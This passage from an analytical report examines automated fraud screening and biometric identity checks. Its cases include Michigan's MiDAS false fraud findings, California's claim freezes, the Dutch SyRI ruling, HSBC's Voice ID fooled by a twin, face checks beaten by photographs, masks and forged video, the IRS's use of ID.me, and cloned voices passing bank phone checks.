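False accusations also brought in money. The state fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. Some of this money came from real fraud. But the state profited from every wrongly accused person who paid and did not appeal, so in the terms of the break-even model for voice checks, its loss share was negative.

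### How often MiDAS was wrong

The first official figures came from appeals. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the state auditor found judges had upheld the agency in 8% of fraud cases, compared with 21% of other cases. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so these figures are weak evidence about uncontested findings.

In December 2016, a partial review by the state put the error rate at 93%. This is still the best-known figure for MiDAS, and Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, applies it to all of the more than 60,000 fraud findings. The completed review, reported in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), gave a lower figure. It covered every finding from October 2013 to August 2015 that the claimant had not appealed. The table's last column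 and last row are calculated from the agency's percentages.

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

Only 15% of the fraud findings that MiDAS made on its own were upheld, which matches the share of correct flags in the earlier base-rate example. In that example, rare fraud and an imperfect model were enough to produce so low a share, whereas MiDAS also had rules that treated mistakes and unanswered letters as fraud.

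Investigators did better than the software, but the agency still reversed almost half of their findings. One likely reason is that staff applied the same rules as the software. The two groups of cases may also have differed from the start, so the 41-percentage-point gap is not an exact measure of how much human review helped.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency argued that most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not meant to commit fraud. However, its earlier *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of that year's reversals to wage averaging, which cannot establish that anyone was overpaid in a particular week. The earlier figures covered only cases with some staff involvement, so both statements could be true. Either way, the penalties were wrong because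 they depended on intent.

### Switching off the automatic findings

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded". In a second *Cahoo* opinion, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan could not determine which director he had warned, and it is unclear whether he did so before or after the launch. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2015) reported that the Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group, sued in April 2015 over what the group called "robo-adjudication". Metro Times published its investigation on 1 July. In August, 22 months after the launch, the agency turned off the automatic fraud findings.

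Accounts differ on why officials turned the system off. The director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, testified that staff had told her it was finding fraud too often. Kohl quotes the company that built the system as saying officials asked to turn it off only when it became "a big enough issue in the papers". Charette credits a lawsuit and federal pressure. The Department of Labor was reviewing the agency that year, but the written objection described by the court dates from 4 September, after the system was turned off. The press and the first lawsuit are therefore more likely explanations, though staff may have found it easier to be heard once the newspapers were interested.

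The agency told the Department of Labor that it had searched the regulations and found no substantive limit on automated decisions. In November the department formally concluded that the practice had violated federal rules.

The agency patched MiDAS by withdrawing only the automatic findings and keeping the rest of the system. Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified, and cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that between January 2020 and December 2022 the agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed most of them, partly through rules in MiDAS. Bridge Michigan reported that the agency eventually chose the consulting firm Deloitte to build a $78 million replacement. In January 2024, the agency expected the new system to be fully working in 2025.

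### From lawsuit to settlement

Victims waited much longer for compensation. In early 2017 the state settled a federal case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, agreeing to suspend collection and review the automated findings. The agency apologised and began refunding more than $20.8 million. The refunds did not compensate anyone for a bankruptcy or a lost home.

In December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. He sued for damages in state court in September 2015. Three weeks after he sued, the agency declared its findings void, and it later returned his money.

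The state argued that Bauserman and the other plaintiffs had sued too late, and an appeals court agreed in 2017. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month deadline ran from the day the state first took a person's money. The ruling allowed Bauserman's claim to proceed but excluded everyone from whom the state had first collected before 9 March 2015, six months before he filed. As a result, most of the people MiDAS accused could not win damages in this case.

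The agency also argued that the state constitution gave the plaintiffs no right to damages. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three. The majority held that a constitutional right must have a remedy, and that courts can award money where no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the dissenters wrote that only the legislature could create a claim for such damages.

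Three months later, in October 2022, the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), the agency had initially estimated that 40,000 or more people were affected, but 8,205 were eligible and 3,206 filed claims. After legal and other fees, $13.2 million remained, or about $4,100 per claimant.

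The federal suit against individual officials was less successful. In 2023, the judges in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) granted Geskey and Moffet-Massey immunity. The trial court had refused to let the plaintiffs represent a wider class. The four who remained had all received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before the state took anything from them, and the judges found no earlier case that clearly made this treatment unlawful.

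Meanwhile, Kohl writes, the agency went on collecting from people who had missed the 30-day deadline, including some who had never received the notice.

### California stops 1.1 million claims

California's Employment Development Department had the opposite problem when the pandemic began, because it paid claims too easily. In May 2020 a federal watchdog warned it to expect at least $1.2 billion in fraud, but it did not introduce some key safeguards until September and October, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California failed to heed warnings of unemployment benefit fraud for months* (2021). The California State Auditor (2021) found that the department had paid $10.4 billion on claims from people whose identity it had not confirmed.

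The department then overcorrected. In December 2020 it used software from a Thomson Reuters subsidiary to review nearly 10 million claims and stopped payment on 1.1 million of them without warning the claimants. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office later reported that 600,000 of the stopped claims, or 55%, were legitimate, a figure KPBS (2022) also gives. According to a Times of San Diego column on the analysts' report, the department would permanently close claimants' accounts unless they proved their identity through ID.me, a private verification company. Many went days or weeks without money.

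At least 55% of the flags were therefore wrong, and some of the other 45% may have been wrong too. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* reports that by February 2021, 409,000 people had verified their identity, 454,000 had never opened the email asking them to, and 71,000 had given up or been unable to prove who they were. The department classed only 67,000 claims as known or suspected fraud, about 6% of those it had stopped. Thieves had good reason to ignore the email, but so did people who had found work, and others may have thought it was a scam. If all 67,000 claims were really fraudulent, the true share of correct flags lies between 6% and 45%.

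As in the base-rate example, the screening would have looked far better if judged by the share of honest claims it flagged. If about 9 million of the 10 million claims were honest, the 600,000 known false flags affected fewer than 7% of them.

The department had already directed Bank of America to freeze 344,000 benefit accounts that autumn, three months before it stopped more than three times as many claims. The California State Auditor found that the department had no plan for helping the legitimate claimants whose accounts were frozen.

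California kept its fraud tools, and the governor's administration asked for tens of millions of dollars more for such measures. The Legislative Analyst's Office urged lawmakers to refuse because the tools made it harder for legitimate claimants to get paid. AP's *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny* reports that the department's director, Nancy Farias, replied that stopping would be a mistake and that people underestimated the amount of identity theft. The department's own count had shown within about two months that hundreds of thousands of the people it had cut off were genuine, but no court or regulator had ordered it to stop screening.

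### The Netherlands: SyRI and childcare benefits

In 2014, the Dutch government introduced SyRI (short for the Dutch for "System Risk Indication"), a legal framework for combining data from different agencies to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. Privacy groups, the country's largest trade union federation and several citizens sued (Jacobson, 2020, *Dutch anti-fraud system violates human rights, court rules*), and a United Nations expert on poverty filed a brief in their support.

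On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled for the claimants, finding that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The problem was that outsiders could not see how SyRI worked or check it. According to Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, there was also a substantial risk that SyRI would discriminate against poor people and ethnic minorities, because the government used it in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

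The government lost because of SyRI's secrecy, not its error rate. That secrecy also made it almost impossible to show publicly how often the system was wrong. Because nobody had done so, SyRI was not broken in the sense that MiDAS was. The lawsuit began in 2018 and took about two years to end a system that had existed for more than five years.

*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes the risk model that the Dutch tax administration used for childcare benefits. The model learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and not having Dutch nationality raised the score. A civil servant reviewed the high-scoring applications but received no explanation of the score, and so had little basis for questioning it. The model only selected people for scrutiny. Much of the financial damage came afterwards, when officials demanded that parents repay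 whole years of benefits over small mistakes.

The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of these parents in 2017. Parents, journalists and members of parliament kept pressing the issue, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. That December, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data.

### Was the fraud large enough to justify the screening?

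The agencies' main defence was that fraud was common and expensive, which was true during the pandemic. California's department said in January 2021 that about $11 billion (9.7%) of the $114 billion it had paid since March 2020 was fraudulent, and that it was investigating another 17%. Before the pandemic the share had been about 6%, according to the Pacific Coast Business Times. Even the MiDAS review upheld about 18,700 fraud findings.

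The department also said its new protections had prevented up to $60 billion in fraudulent payments, which is much harder to believe. It had paid $114 billion on 19.5 million claims, or about $5,800 each. At that average, $60 billion would represent more than 10 million claims. Fraudsters may have sought more than the average claimant, but the figure is plausible only if they sought several times as much. The claims California stopped also included at least 600,000 honest ones, and delaying those payments prevented no fraud.

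Agencies recovered little of what they lost. Bridge Michigan reported that an audit found at least $3.9 billion in improper pandemic payments in Michigan, most of which the state was unlikely to get back. By the end of 2023, the state had charged 162 people, convicted 90 and recovered more than $90 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023). The amount recovered is a little over 2% of the improper payments, though not all of those were fraudulent.

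A low recovery rate does not mean there was little fraud, since organised criminals move money quickly. Many improper payments also went to people who had misunderstood the rules. If anything, the low rate strengthens the case for checking identities before the first payment. It does little to justify California's decision in December 2020 to cut off existing recipients first and investigate afterwards. It does not justify MiDAS's approach either. MiDAS pursued old claims, often from people who had since gone back to work, so waiting a few weeks for a human to read the file would have cost the state very little.

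The same calculation should include honest claimants' losses. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that California improperly denied eligible workers between $500 million and $1 billion in benefits a year, according to the insurance agency Word & Brown. Fraud screening accounts for only part of this, but the department left these losses out when it announced how much money it had kept from criminals.

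### Studies of cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden and colleagues, 2022), a report from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, covers 61 cases from several countries in which public bodies cancelled an automated system. The reasons included doubts about whether the system worked, lawsuits, press investigations and public protest, and often several applied at once. Michigan fits this pattern well.

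*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 cases in which public and private organisations abandoned an algorithm because of the harm it did or might do. It divides the process into six phases, from the discovery of a problem through public argument to the decision and the system's end, and notes that campaigners often repeat some phases.

Both studies selected cases by their outcome, which limits what they can show about causes. Suppose that critical press coverage preceded half of all cancellations. This could mean that bad publicity is effective, or that most controversial systems get bad publicity, including the many that stay in use. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a list of systems that drew similar criticism and were not cancelled. California's claim screening would belong on that list because the state's own analysts published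 a high error rate for it, and the administration asked for more money for fraud prevention.

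## 2017 to 2022: the first public defeats of voice and face checks

In 2017, while benefit agencies were wrongly accusing honest claimants, voice and face checks began to fail publicly by accepting impostors. One company switched off its face check the day after a television programme showed children fooling it. Two years before that programme, a reporter's brother had fooled HSBC's voice check, but the bank kept the service and enrolled millions more customers.

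### The twin test at HSBC

Dan Simmons, a reporter for the BBC technology programme *Click*, opened an HSBC account and enrolled in Voice ID. To log in by telephone, customers gave their account details and date of birth and then spoke a fixed phrase. Simmons's non-identical twin, Joe, called the bank and imitated his brother. The BBC (2017) reported that the software rejected him seven times and accepted him on the eighth attempt.

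Joe could then see balances and recent transactions, and the system offered to transfer money between accounts, but he could not withdraw any. According to Finextra's *Twins fool HSBC voice biometrics*, HSBC said that callers who passed could move money only between linked accounts, not to third parties. The immediate loss would have been small, though recent transactions can help a thief answer security questions elsewhere.

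The number of attempts the system allowed was more worrying than the single success. A *Click* researcher deliberately failed 20 times in 12 minutes, and the system still allowed another try. If tries are independent, an imitator with an 8.3% chance per try has an even chance of getting in within eight. A limit of three tries would cut this to 23%, while 20 tries would raise it to 82%. One success is too little to estimate Joe's real chance, and he may have improved with practice, but a limit would have helped against any imitator with little inconvenience to honest customers. Vladimiro Sassone, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Southampton, told the BBC that a system should be able to decide after two attempts and then alert the bank and the customer.

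HSBC replied that twins have similar voiceprints, and that Voice ID had significantly reduced fraud and was more secure than PINs and passwords. Finextra reported that the bank would make the system more sensitive, but the BBC reported only that it would "review" ways to do so. Neither article mentions a new threshold or a limit on attempts, so customers could not tell whether HSBC had patched the check.

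HSBC had a point about twins, since few thieves are their victim's twin. However, non-identical twins are no more alike genetically than other siblings, and the bank had advertised software that checked more than 100 characteristics of a voice. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey suggested adding something the customer knows or has, such as a PIN. That would have made the check much harder to beat, but also brought back the PINs that Voice ID was meant to replace.

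Sassone also asked how customers could prove that an imitator had called, "especially if the bank is claiming the system is perfect". Ross Anderson had described the same liability problem in British cash-machine disputes. The BBC also interviewed a founder of Lyrebird, a start-up that was developing software to copy voices from a few minutes of recorded speech and had held it back because of the risks. HSBC therefore had public warning that people unrelated to a customer might soon be able to imitate the customer's voice.

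### What HSBC counted as prevented fraud

About half a million customers used Voice ID at the time of the test, according to IBTimes UK. By February 2022, 3.2 million had registered. The bank defended the service in March 2020 by announcing that it had prevented almost £400 million of fraud in 2019 (HSBC UK, 2020). It reported another £208 million that October for the year so far (HSBC UK, 2020), and in May 2021 it gave a figure of £249 million for the previous year (HSBC UK, 2021). *72% fall in telephone banking fraud attempts recorded by HSBC UK* (Shaw, 2022) provides later counts of fraudulent calls.

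| Period | Fraudulent calls detected | Money HSBC said it had protected |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | more than 17,000 | £395 million |
| 2020 | 11,905 | £208 million by mid-October |
| Year to May 2021 | not given | £249 million |
| 2021 | about 7,000 | not given |
| Launch to May 2021 | more than 43,000 | £981 million |

The March 2020 announcement is ambiguous about the period the £395 million covers, because it also sets that figure beside the 29,000 fraudulent calls detected since the launch in 2016. Later figures show that it must cover 2019 alone. If £395 million were the total since the launch, HSBC would have needed to protect another £586 million by May 2021. It claimed £249 million for the last 12 months of that period, leaving £337 million for a few months in early 2020. But its total for January to mid-October 2020 was only £208 million.

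HSBC did not define "prevented". Its totals since launch and for 2019 both work out at about £23,000 per detected call. That is a lot for a thief to take by telephone, particularly through a service that in 2017 did not let callers pay third parties on a voice match alone. The bank may well have counted the full balance of every account the callers tried to enter. If each of the 17,000 callers in 2019 would have stolen £5,000, the loss would have been £85 million. If the old security questions would have stopped half of them, the additional loss prevented by Voice ID would be £42.5 million, or about a ninth of the announced figure. These assumptions are illustrative, but any estimate of prevented fraud needs similar ones.

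The counts also combine two checks, and HSBC did not publish separate results for them. Voice ID compared callers' voices with the account holder's voiceprint and with a library of known fraudsters' voices. The library could catch a repeat offender even if every customer still used a PIN, so its successes don't support letting customers log in by voice.

The number of detected calls also does not show how well the software worked, because it rises when more criminals call and falls when they give up or learn to pass. HSBC attributed the doubling of detected calls in 2019 to data breaches, phishing emails and scam texts. When the count fell by 41% in 2021, the bank presented this as good news too. According to FStech's *HSBC telephone fraud drops dramatically with voice biometrics*, the bank largely credited Voice ID with the lower fraud figures of January 2022. Both explanations could be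 correct, but then neither a rise nor a fall in the count shows whether the check got better or worse.

HSBC's best evidence was a 60% fall in the number of telephone payment fraud victims between January 2021 and January 2022, since this measures successful fraud. But it compares only two months, and Britain was in a pandemic lockdown during the first. Criminals were also changing their methods. David Callington, HSBC UK's head of fraud, warned of an increase in scams that trick customers into making a bank transfer. A voice check can't stop these, because the real customer makes the payment.

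The 2019 figures allow a rough test with the break-even model. HSBC verified customers by voice 8.75 million times that year, so it detected about 19 fraudulent calls per 10,000 verifications. With the model's illustrative values (50p saved per call and a £5,000 loss, half of it paid by the bank), Voice ID saved HSBC money only if it raised an attacker's chance of success by less than about 10 percentage points. HSBC claimed that Voice ID lowered that chance. The claim could be tested with data on how often attackers passed each check, or on how much fraud enrolled and unenrolled customers suffered, but HSBC did not publish either.

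HSBC became slightly more careful in its claims. In May 2021 it still said that fraudsters "can't replicate someone's voice". Nine months later Callington called replicating a voice "extremely difficult".

### Parcel lockers that opened for a photograph

In October 2019 a school science club from Jiaxing, in eastern China, showed a television programme that a printed photograph of the recipient's face could open a Hive Box parcel locker. Hive Box claimed to run the world's largest network of such lockers. Sixth Tone's *Facial-Recognition Smart Lockers Hacked by Fourth-Graders* reports that the presenter repeated this presentation attack, which failed only when the photograph was unsteady. Hive Box suspended the facial-recognition feature the next day.

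The lockers' cameras recorded a flat image, so they could not easily tell a live face from a picture of one. *Hive Box stings users with buggy machines* (Song, 2019) reported that payment systems such as WeChat's also measured depth. A Tsinghua University professor told Sixth Tone that people therefore need not worry about paying by face. Depth sensing made forgery harder, but masks also have depth. Two months later, the AI company Kneron reported fooling payment and airport terminals with masks and photographs (Roberts, 2019, *Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos*).

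Hive Box should have known about the risk. In January 2019, China's market regulator had found that photographs could open 15% of leading smart locks that used face recognition. Simple fakes kept working for years. OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025) describes local government staff in Wenzhou who wore printed masks of absent colleagues to clock them in. An attendance system protects little money, so its owner has little reason to buy a better sensor.

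### A laptop login that stopped working in the dark

Windows Hello, the face login built into Windows, used infrared sensors to scan a user's face in three dimensions, which also let it work in the dark. In April 2025, Microsoft repaired the check with an update that required an ordinary colour camera to see the face as well. Bowden then had to turn on a light or brighten his screen before his laptop would recognise him, as he reports in *Windows Hello face unlock no longer works in the dark*.

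Microsoft made the change because of a flaw that let an attacker at the computer impersonate its owner. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-26644* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public database of security flaws, gives the flaw a severity of 5.1 out of 10. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Disabled Windows Hello Facial Recognition in the Dark*, Microsoft knew of no criminal use of the flaw and mentioned the new requirement only in its release notes. Many users mistook the change for a bug.

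The patch was sensible because a forger now has to produce a fake that works in both infrared and visible light, and most of the affected laptops already had both cameras. Microsoft could also deliver it to everyone through a routine update, while a locker company would have to replace hardware on the street. But some users found a way to restore login in the dark, which presumably restored the old weakness too. Fewer of them might have tried if Microsoft had explained the change more prominently.

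### The Chinese tax-invoice fraud

Chinese prosecutors announced a much more expensive failure in January 2021. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, a group had bought high-definition photographs and personal information on the black market and used them to pass the face check on a government-run tax platform. The group then used a shell company to issue false tax invoices with a face value of 500 million yuan (about $76 million), though the tax lost would have been only a fraction of this.

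The group used an injection attack. Its forged videos appeared to show a live person making the movements that active liveness detection requires, and the platform accepted them as coming from a phone's camera. The attack bypassed the camera, so a better depth sensor would not have helped.

The two people whom prosecutors charged had been operating since 2018. The lockers' weakness was shown on television, but these two had every reason to hide the one they exploited, and apparently only an investigation into their invoices exposed it. A court imprisoned both and fined them up to 70,000 yuan, according to Zhu's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*. The prosecutors advised the public to guard their photographs, identity numbers and other personal information. This is reasonable advice about identity numbers, but people can hardly keep their faces secret, and only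 the platform's operators could make it reject forged video.

### The US tax agency and ID.me

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) backed away from making a face check compulsory, although nobody had publicly broken the check. In June 2021 it had hired ID.me, which California also used to verify benefit claimants. Online users proved their identity with a document and a selfie, and the IRS planned to make this process mandatory in summer 2022, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

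Lawmakers of both parties objected to the IRS's use of face recognition. Republican senators complained in a letter on 3 February 2022 (Thomson Reuters, *Under Pressure from Congress, The IRS won’t use Facial Recognition*). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote to the agency on 7 February, and the IRS (2022) announced the same day that it would "transition away" from third-party face recognition. Wyden welcomed the decision and said that "no one should be forced to submit to facial recognition" for critical government services, according to ExecutiveGov.

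Two weeks later the IRS (2022) patched the process by making face recognition optional. Taxpayers could now choose a live video interview that used no biometric data, though the interviewers also worked for ID.me. Anyone who preferred the selfie check could still use it. The IRS promised to delete the selfies and to work toward using Login.gov, the government's own login service, after that year's filing deadline.

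The main obstacle to leaving ID.me was the lack of an adequate replacement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recounts the history in *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025). Federal rules required a level of identity proof that Login.gov did not offer, and Treasury officials said ID.me was the only certified supplier in 2021. A law passed that March also required the IRS to open a portal for advance child tax credit payments, so the agency used an existing Treasury purchasing agreement to save time.

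Going back to the old system would have shut out many honest people. The IRS commissioner testified in 2022 that about 70% of users passed ID.me's process, compared with about 40% under the knowledge-based system it replaced. These figures include impostors as well as honest people, so a higher pass rate does not by itself show that a check is better. ID.me told Biometric Update that its system had also reduced fraud significantly.

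GAO reports that ID.me sent the IRS an hourly list of fraudulent users who had passed its identity check. The list let the agency investigate them, but it is also evidence that the check regularly failed. ID.me's officials argued that the IRS's privacy rules, which required the company to delete biometric data within 24 to 48 hours, had weakened its defences against fraud.

The contract also gave ID.me a questionable incentive. The IRS paid only for users who passed, so ID.me earned nothing from the agency for correctly rejecting an impostor. V3Gate, the reseller through which the IRS bought the service, said this encouraged good performance, and it did give ID.me a reason to help honest people pass. Fraud reports and the risk of losing the contract gave ID.me a reason to reject impostors, but GAO found that the IRS had no measurable goals for the programme and no documented procedure for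 regularly evaluating the supplier. The IRS agreed to fix both.

Login.gov was not ready after the 2022 filing deadline. In March 2023 an inspector general found that the agency that runs it had misled other agencies about its compliance with the federal standard. That December the IRS chose ID.me for its new tax-filing service, Direct File, as the only qualified option, according to Biometric Update's *US tax office chooses ID.me over Login.gov for digital ID pilot*. Login.gov was certified in October 2024, after adding its own face recognition, according to Nextgov's *IRS isn’t sufficiently checking the performance of its identity proofing vendor* (2025). The same month, lawmakers again urged the IRS to end its reliance on ID.me, in a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (*Warren, Wyden, Porter Call on Treasury, IRS to Improve Direct File*, 2024).

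The IRS, by contrast, kept buying from ID.me. It committed $234.7 million to the company's identity checks between June 2021 and April 2025, or about $60 million a year. In December 2025 it signed a new agreement worth up to $1 billion over five years, according to Collins (2026), or at most an average of $200 million a year. In January, more than a year after Login.gov had met the standard, the IRS posted its *ID.me Sole Source Justification* (2026), which, judging by its title, defended buying from ID.me without a competition.

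*IRS proposal would have company preserve biometric data longer* (2026) describes a plan that would also weaken the privacy promises of 2022. ID.me would keep taxpayers' biometric scans while their account was active and for 36 months afterwards, to help investigators. Keeping the data could help catch people who enrol repeatedly under different names, but it would also give thieves far more face scans to steal.

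ID.me grew well beyond the tax agency, and by July 2026 it counted more than 172 million members and 22 federal agency customers. *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale* (Kimery, 2026) reports that Social Security has 105 million online accounts and relies on both ID.me and Login.gov. In the autumn of 2026 the Treasury made ID.me compulsory for TreasuryDirect, its website for buying savings bonds. *Wyden and Warren oppose TreasuryDirect's mandatory ID.me* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that a Treasury official cited security, while ID.me said it outperformed the alternatives on usability, access and fraud prevention.

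Wyden and Warren objected partly because the White House budget office had just directed agencies to make Login.gov the government's universal login (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire*). The IRS replied that it now offered taxpayers several ways to verify their identity. After a breach known as Nexus, lawmakers of both parties also questioned ID.me and four other companies on 1 December about how they protect personal data (Otto, 2026, *Bipartisan lawmakers press ID verification companies on Nexus breach*).

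### Why the responses differed

Hive Box could easily withdraw its face check because the feature was still on trial and the lockers were already widely used, having handled 2.5 billion parcels the year before. Keeping it would have embarrassed the company, which was considering a stock-market listing, because every viewer understood what the children had done.

HSBC had a fallback too, so the availability of a substitute cannot fully explain the difference. Customers could use a telephone security number, as they had before. But the bank had just told them this method was slower and less secure, and returning to it would have meant losing the time saved on every call. At the illustrative 50p per call, the 8.75 million verifications in 2019 would have saved about £4.4 million. The embarrassment was also easier to contain, because no customer had lost money and HSBC could present the twins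 as a special case.

Withdrawing the voice check would have been easiest for HSBC in 2017, when it had only half a million users. Five years later, the bank would have had to discard more than six times as many voiceprints. The service looked safer and became harder to abandon with each year that passed without a public disaster.

The IRS had more trouble finding a substitute, and its critics were harder to ignore because Congress controls its budget. It announced a retreat four days after the Republican senators' letter. Critics had forced this concession without a technical defeat, but the IRS could carry out only part of it because it had no replacement. When one became available in 2024, more than a hundred million people already had ID.me accounts, and moving them would have brought new costs and complaints.

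## 2023 and 2024: cloned voices pass phone checks that stay in service

In 2017 the start-up Lyrebird held back its voice-copying software because of the risks. By early 2023 anyone could make a voice clone for free, and over the next two years journalists used clones of their own voices to get past the telephone checks of three British banks and Centrelink, Australia's benefits service. The institutions kept the checks. The banks said that they had seen no fraud, that voice was safer than security questions, that it was one of several security checks, or that customers did not have to use it.

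### The tests at Lloyds, Centrelink, Santander and Halifax

In February 2023 the reporter Joseph Cox called Lloyds Bank and played recordings from his laptop instead of speaking. He had uploaded about five minutes of his speech to ElevenLabs, a voice software company, to create a clone that could read out any text he typed. Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* (2023) reports that the bank's automated system asked for his date of birth, which he typed in, and then for the phrase "my voice is my password", which he played. This gave him access to his balances and a list of recent transactions and transfers.

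The system had rejected the clone several times before that, and Cox kept adjusting it to sound more natural until it passed. Lloyds's check could therefore stop a mediocre clone, but the failed attempts apparently did not lock the account. The BBC had found the same weakness at HSBC six years earlier.

In March 2023, Nick Evershed of Guardian Australia cloned his voice from four minutes of speech. He used the clone and his customer reference number to get into his Centrelink self-service account. At the time, about 3.8 million Centrelink voiceprints and 7.1 million tax-office voiceprints were in use. The AI Incident Database's *Australian Journalist Able to Access Centrelink Account Using AI Audio* mentions access only to Centrelink, but Centrelink and the tax office both used software from Nuance, according to Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*. Biometric Update's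 *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* notes that the Guardian did not disclose how many attempts Evershed needed.

In 2024, the BBC's Shari Vahl tested two banks' phone checks with a clone of her own voice, which an expert had made from a radio interview. She reports in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* that Santander's system recognised her registered phone number, asked for her voice and accepted the clone. Halifax accepted it too. She first played the clone through studio speakers, and it also worked when she repeated the test at home with an ordinary iPad.

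A thief would have needed Vahl's unlocked phone, which she thought would be difficult to get but quite possible after a snatch theft. BioCatch, a supplier of fraud detection software, reports in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that fraud with stolen devices rose 112% in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. Vahl did not test whether a call from another phone that displayed her number would have passed.

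Cox and Vahl both used presentation attacks, which Santander's system was supposed to resist. When the bank introduced the system, Retail Banker International reported that it could detect a recording.

All three journalists cloned their own voices, already knew their own details and reported a success, so their tests do not show how often a clone would pass. Vahl's test was the most realistic in one respect, because her clone needed only speech she had already broadcast.

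### The replies from banks and agencies

Lloyds told Cox that it had not seen anyone use a synthetic voice to defraud its customers, and that criminals preferred other methods. It credited its voice check with a significant fall in telephone banking fraud. It said that the check was optional, safer than knowledge-based authentication and one layer of its security, and that it was deploying countermeasures against synthetic voices.

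Halifax, which is in the same banking group as Lloyds, gave Vahl almost the same statement the following year. If the group had extended its countermeasures to Halifax by then, they did not stop her cloned voice. Santander likewise said that it had seen no fraud resulting from Voice ID and that it used further checks depending on what the customer wanted to do.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, said on its website that its system included liveness detection. Nuance referred the Guardian to a blog post with a claimed accuracy of 86% to 99% in detecting synthetic voices. Suppose this means the detector misses 1% to 14% of clones. If tries were independent, a clone that matched the voiceprint would get past the detector within five tries 53% of the time at 86% accuracy (1 − 0.86⁵) and 5% of the time at 99%. Repeating the same recording would help an attacker less, but Cox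 changed his clone between attempts, which makes his tries closer to independent.

### The Senate's letters to six banks

American politicians noticed the tests. Cox's *Senator Asks Big Banks How They’re Going to Stop AI Cloned Voices* reports that on 4 May 2023 Sherrod Brown, who chaired the US Senate's banking committee, wrote to JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley, Charles Schwab and TD Bank. The week before, a Wall Street Journal reporter had described fooling her own bank's credit card line with a clone of her voice.

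In his letter to TD Bank, Brown complained that banks marketed voice checks as safe without telling customers about the risks (Senate Banking Committee, 2023). He gave the bank two weeks to explain what a caller could see after passing the check, how often the bank reviewed the technology, what it was doing about AI and how it responded to breaches. He did not ask how often clones passed in the bank's own tests or how much money customers had lost, so TD Bank could have answered every question without disclosing an error rate.

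On 6 July Brown and three other senators wrote to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer finance. They had compared the replies and concluded that banks lacked a "uniform and robust approach" to AI-driven threats (Senate Banking Committee, 2023). They asked the bureau to review the risks and use its existing powers to protect consumers.

A lack of uniformity is not necessarily bad, because if every bank used the same detector, a cloned voice that fooled one bank would fool them all. A lack of robustness is a more serious criticism, but the senators did not say which banks had weak defences or what was missing. Their letter is evidence of little more than that the banks' answers did not reassure the committee.

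### Did anyone steal money with a clone?

A successful clone is hard for a bank to notice because the bank's records show an ordinary login, with the right details and a matching voice. The bank finds out only if the customer complains and somebody works out that the caller was an impostor. A thief who listens to the balance and hangs up may give the customer nothing to complain about. Lloyds and Santander may well have been truthful in saying they had seen no fraud, but that is weak evidence that none occurred unless they had a reliable way of recognising it. Cyber Daily reports that the Guardian began its investigation after hearing that people were already using a free tool to get past phone verification, though this is only hearsay.

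The total amount stolen is a better test, because customers usually notice missing money. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, publishes annual figures for telephone banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into a customer's telephone account and makes an unauthorised transfer. The table's figures for the years to 2015 come from *Fraud the Facts 2021* (2021), and the later ones come from the 2026 report. The last column is calculated from the other two.

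| Year | Losses | Cases | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | £14.7m | 7,095 | £2,100 |
| 2013 | £13.1m | 5,596 | £2,300 |
| 2014 | £16.8m | 5,778 | £2,900 |
| 2015 | £32.3m | 11,380 | £2,800 |
| 2016 | £29.6m | 10,495 | £2,800 |
| 2017 | £28.4m | 9,577 | £3,000 |
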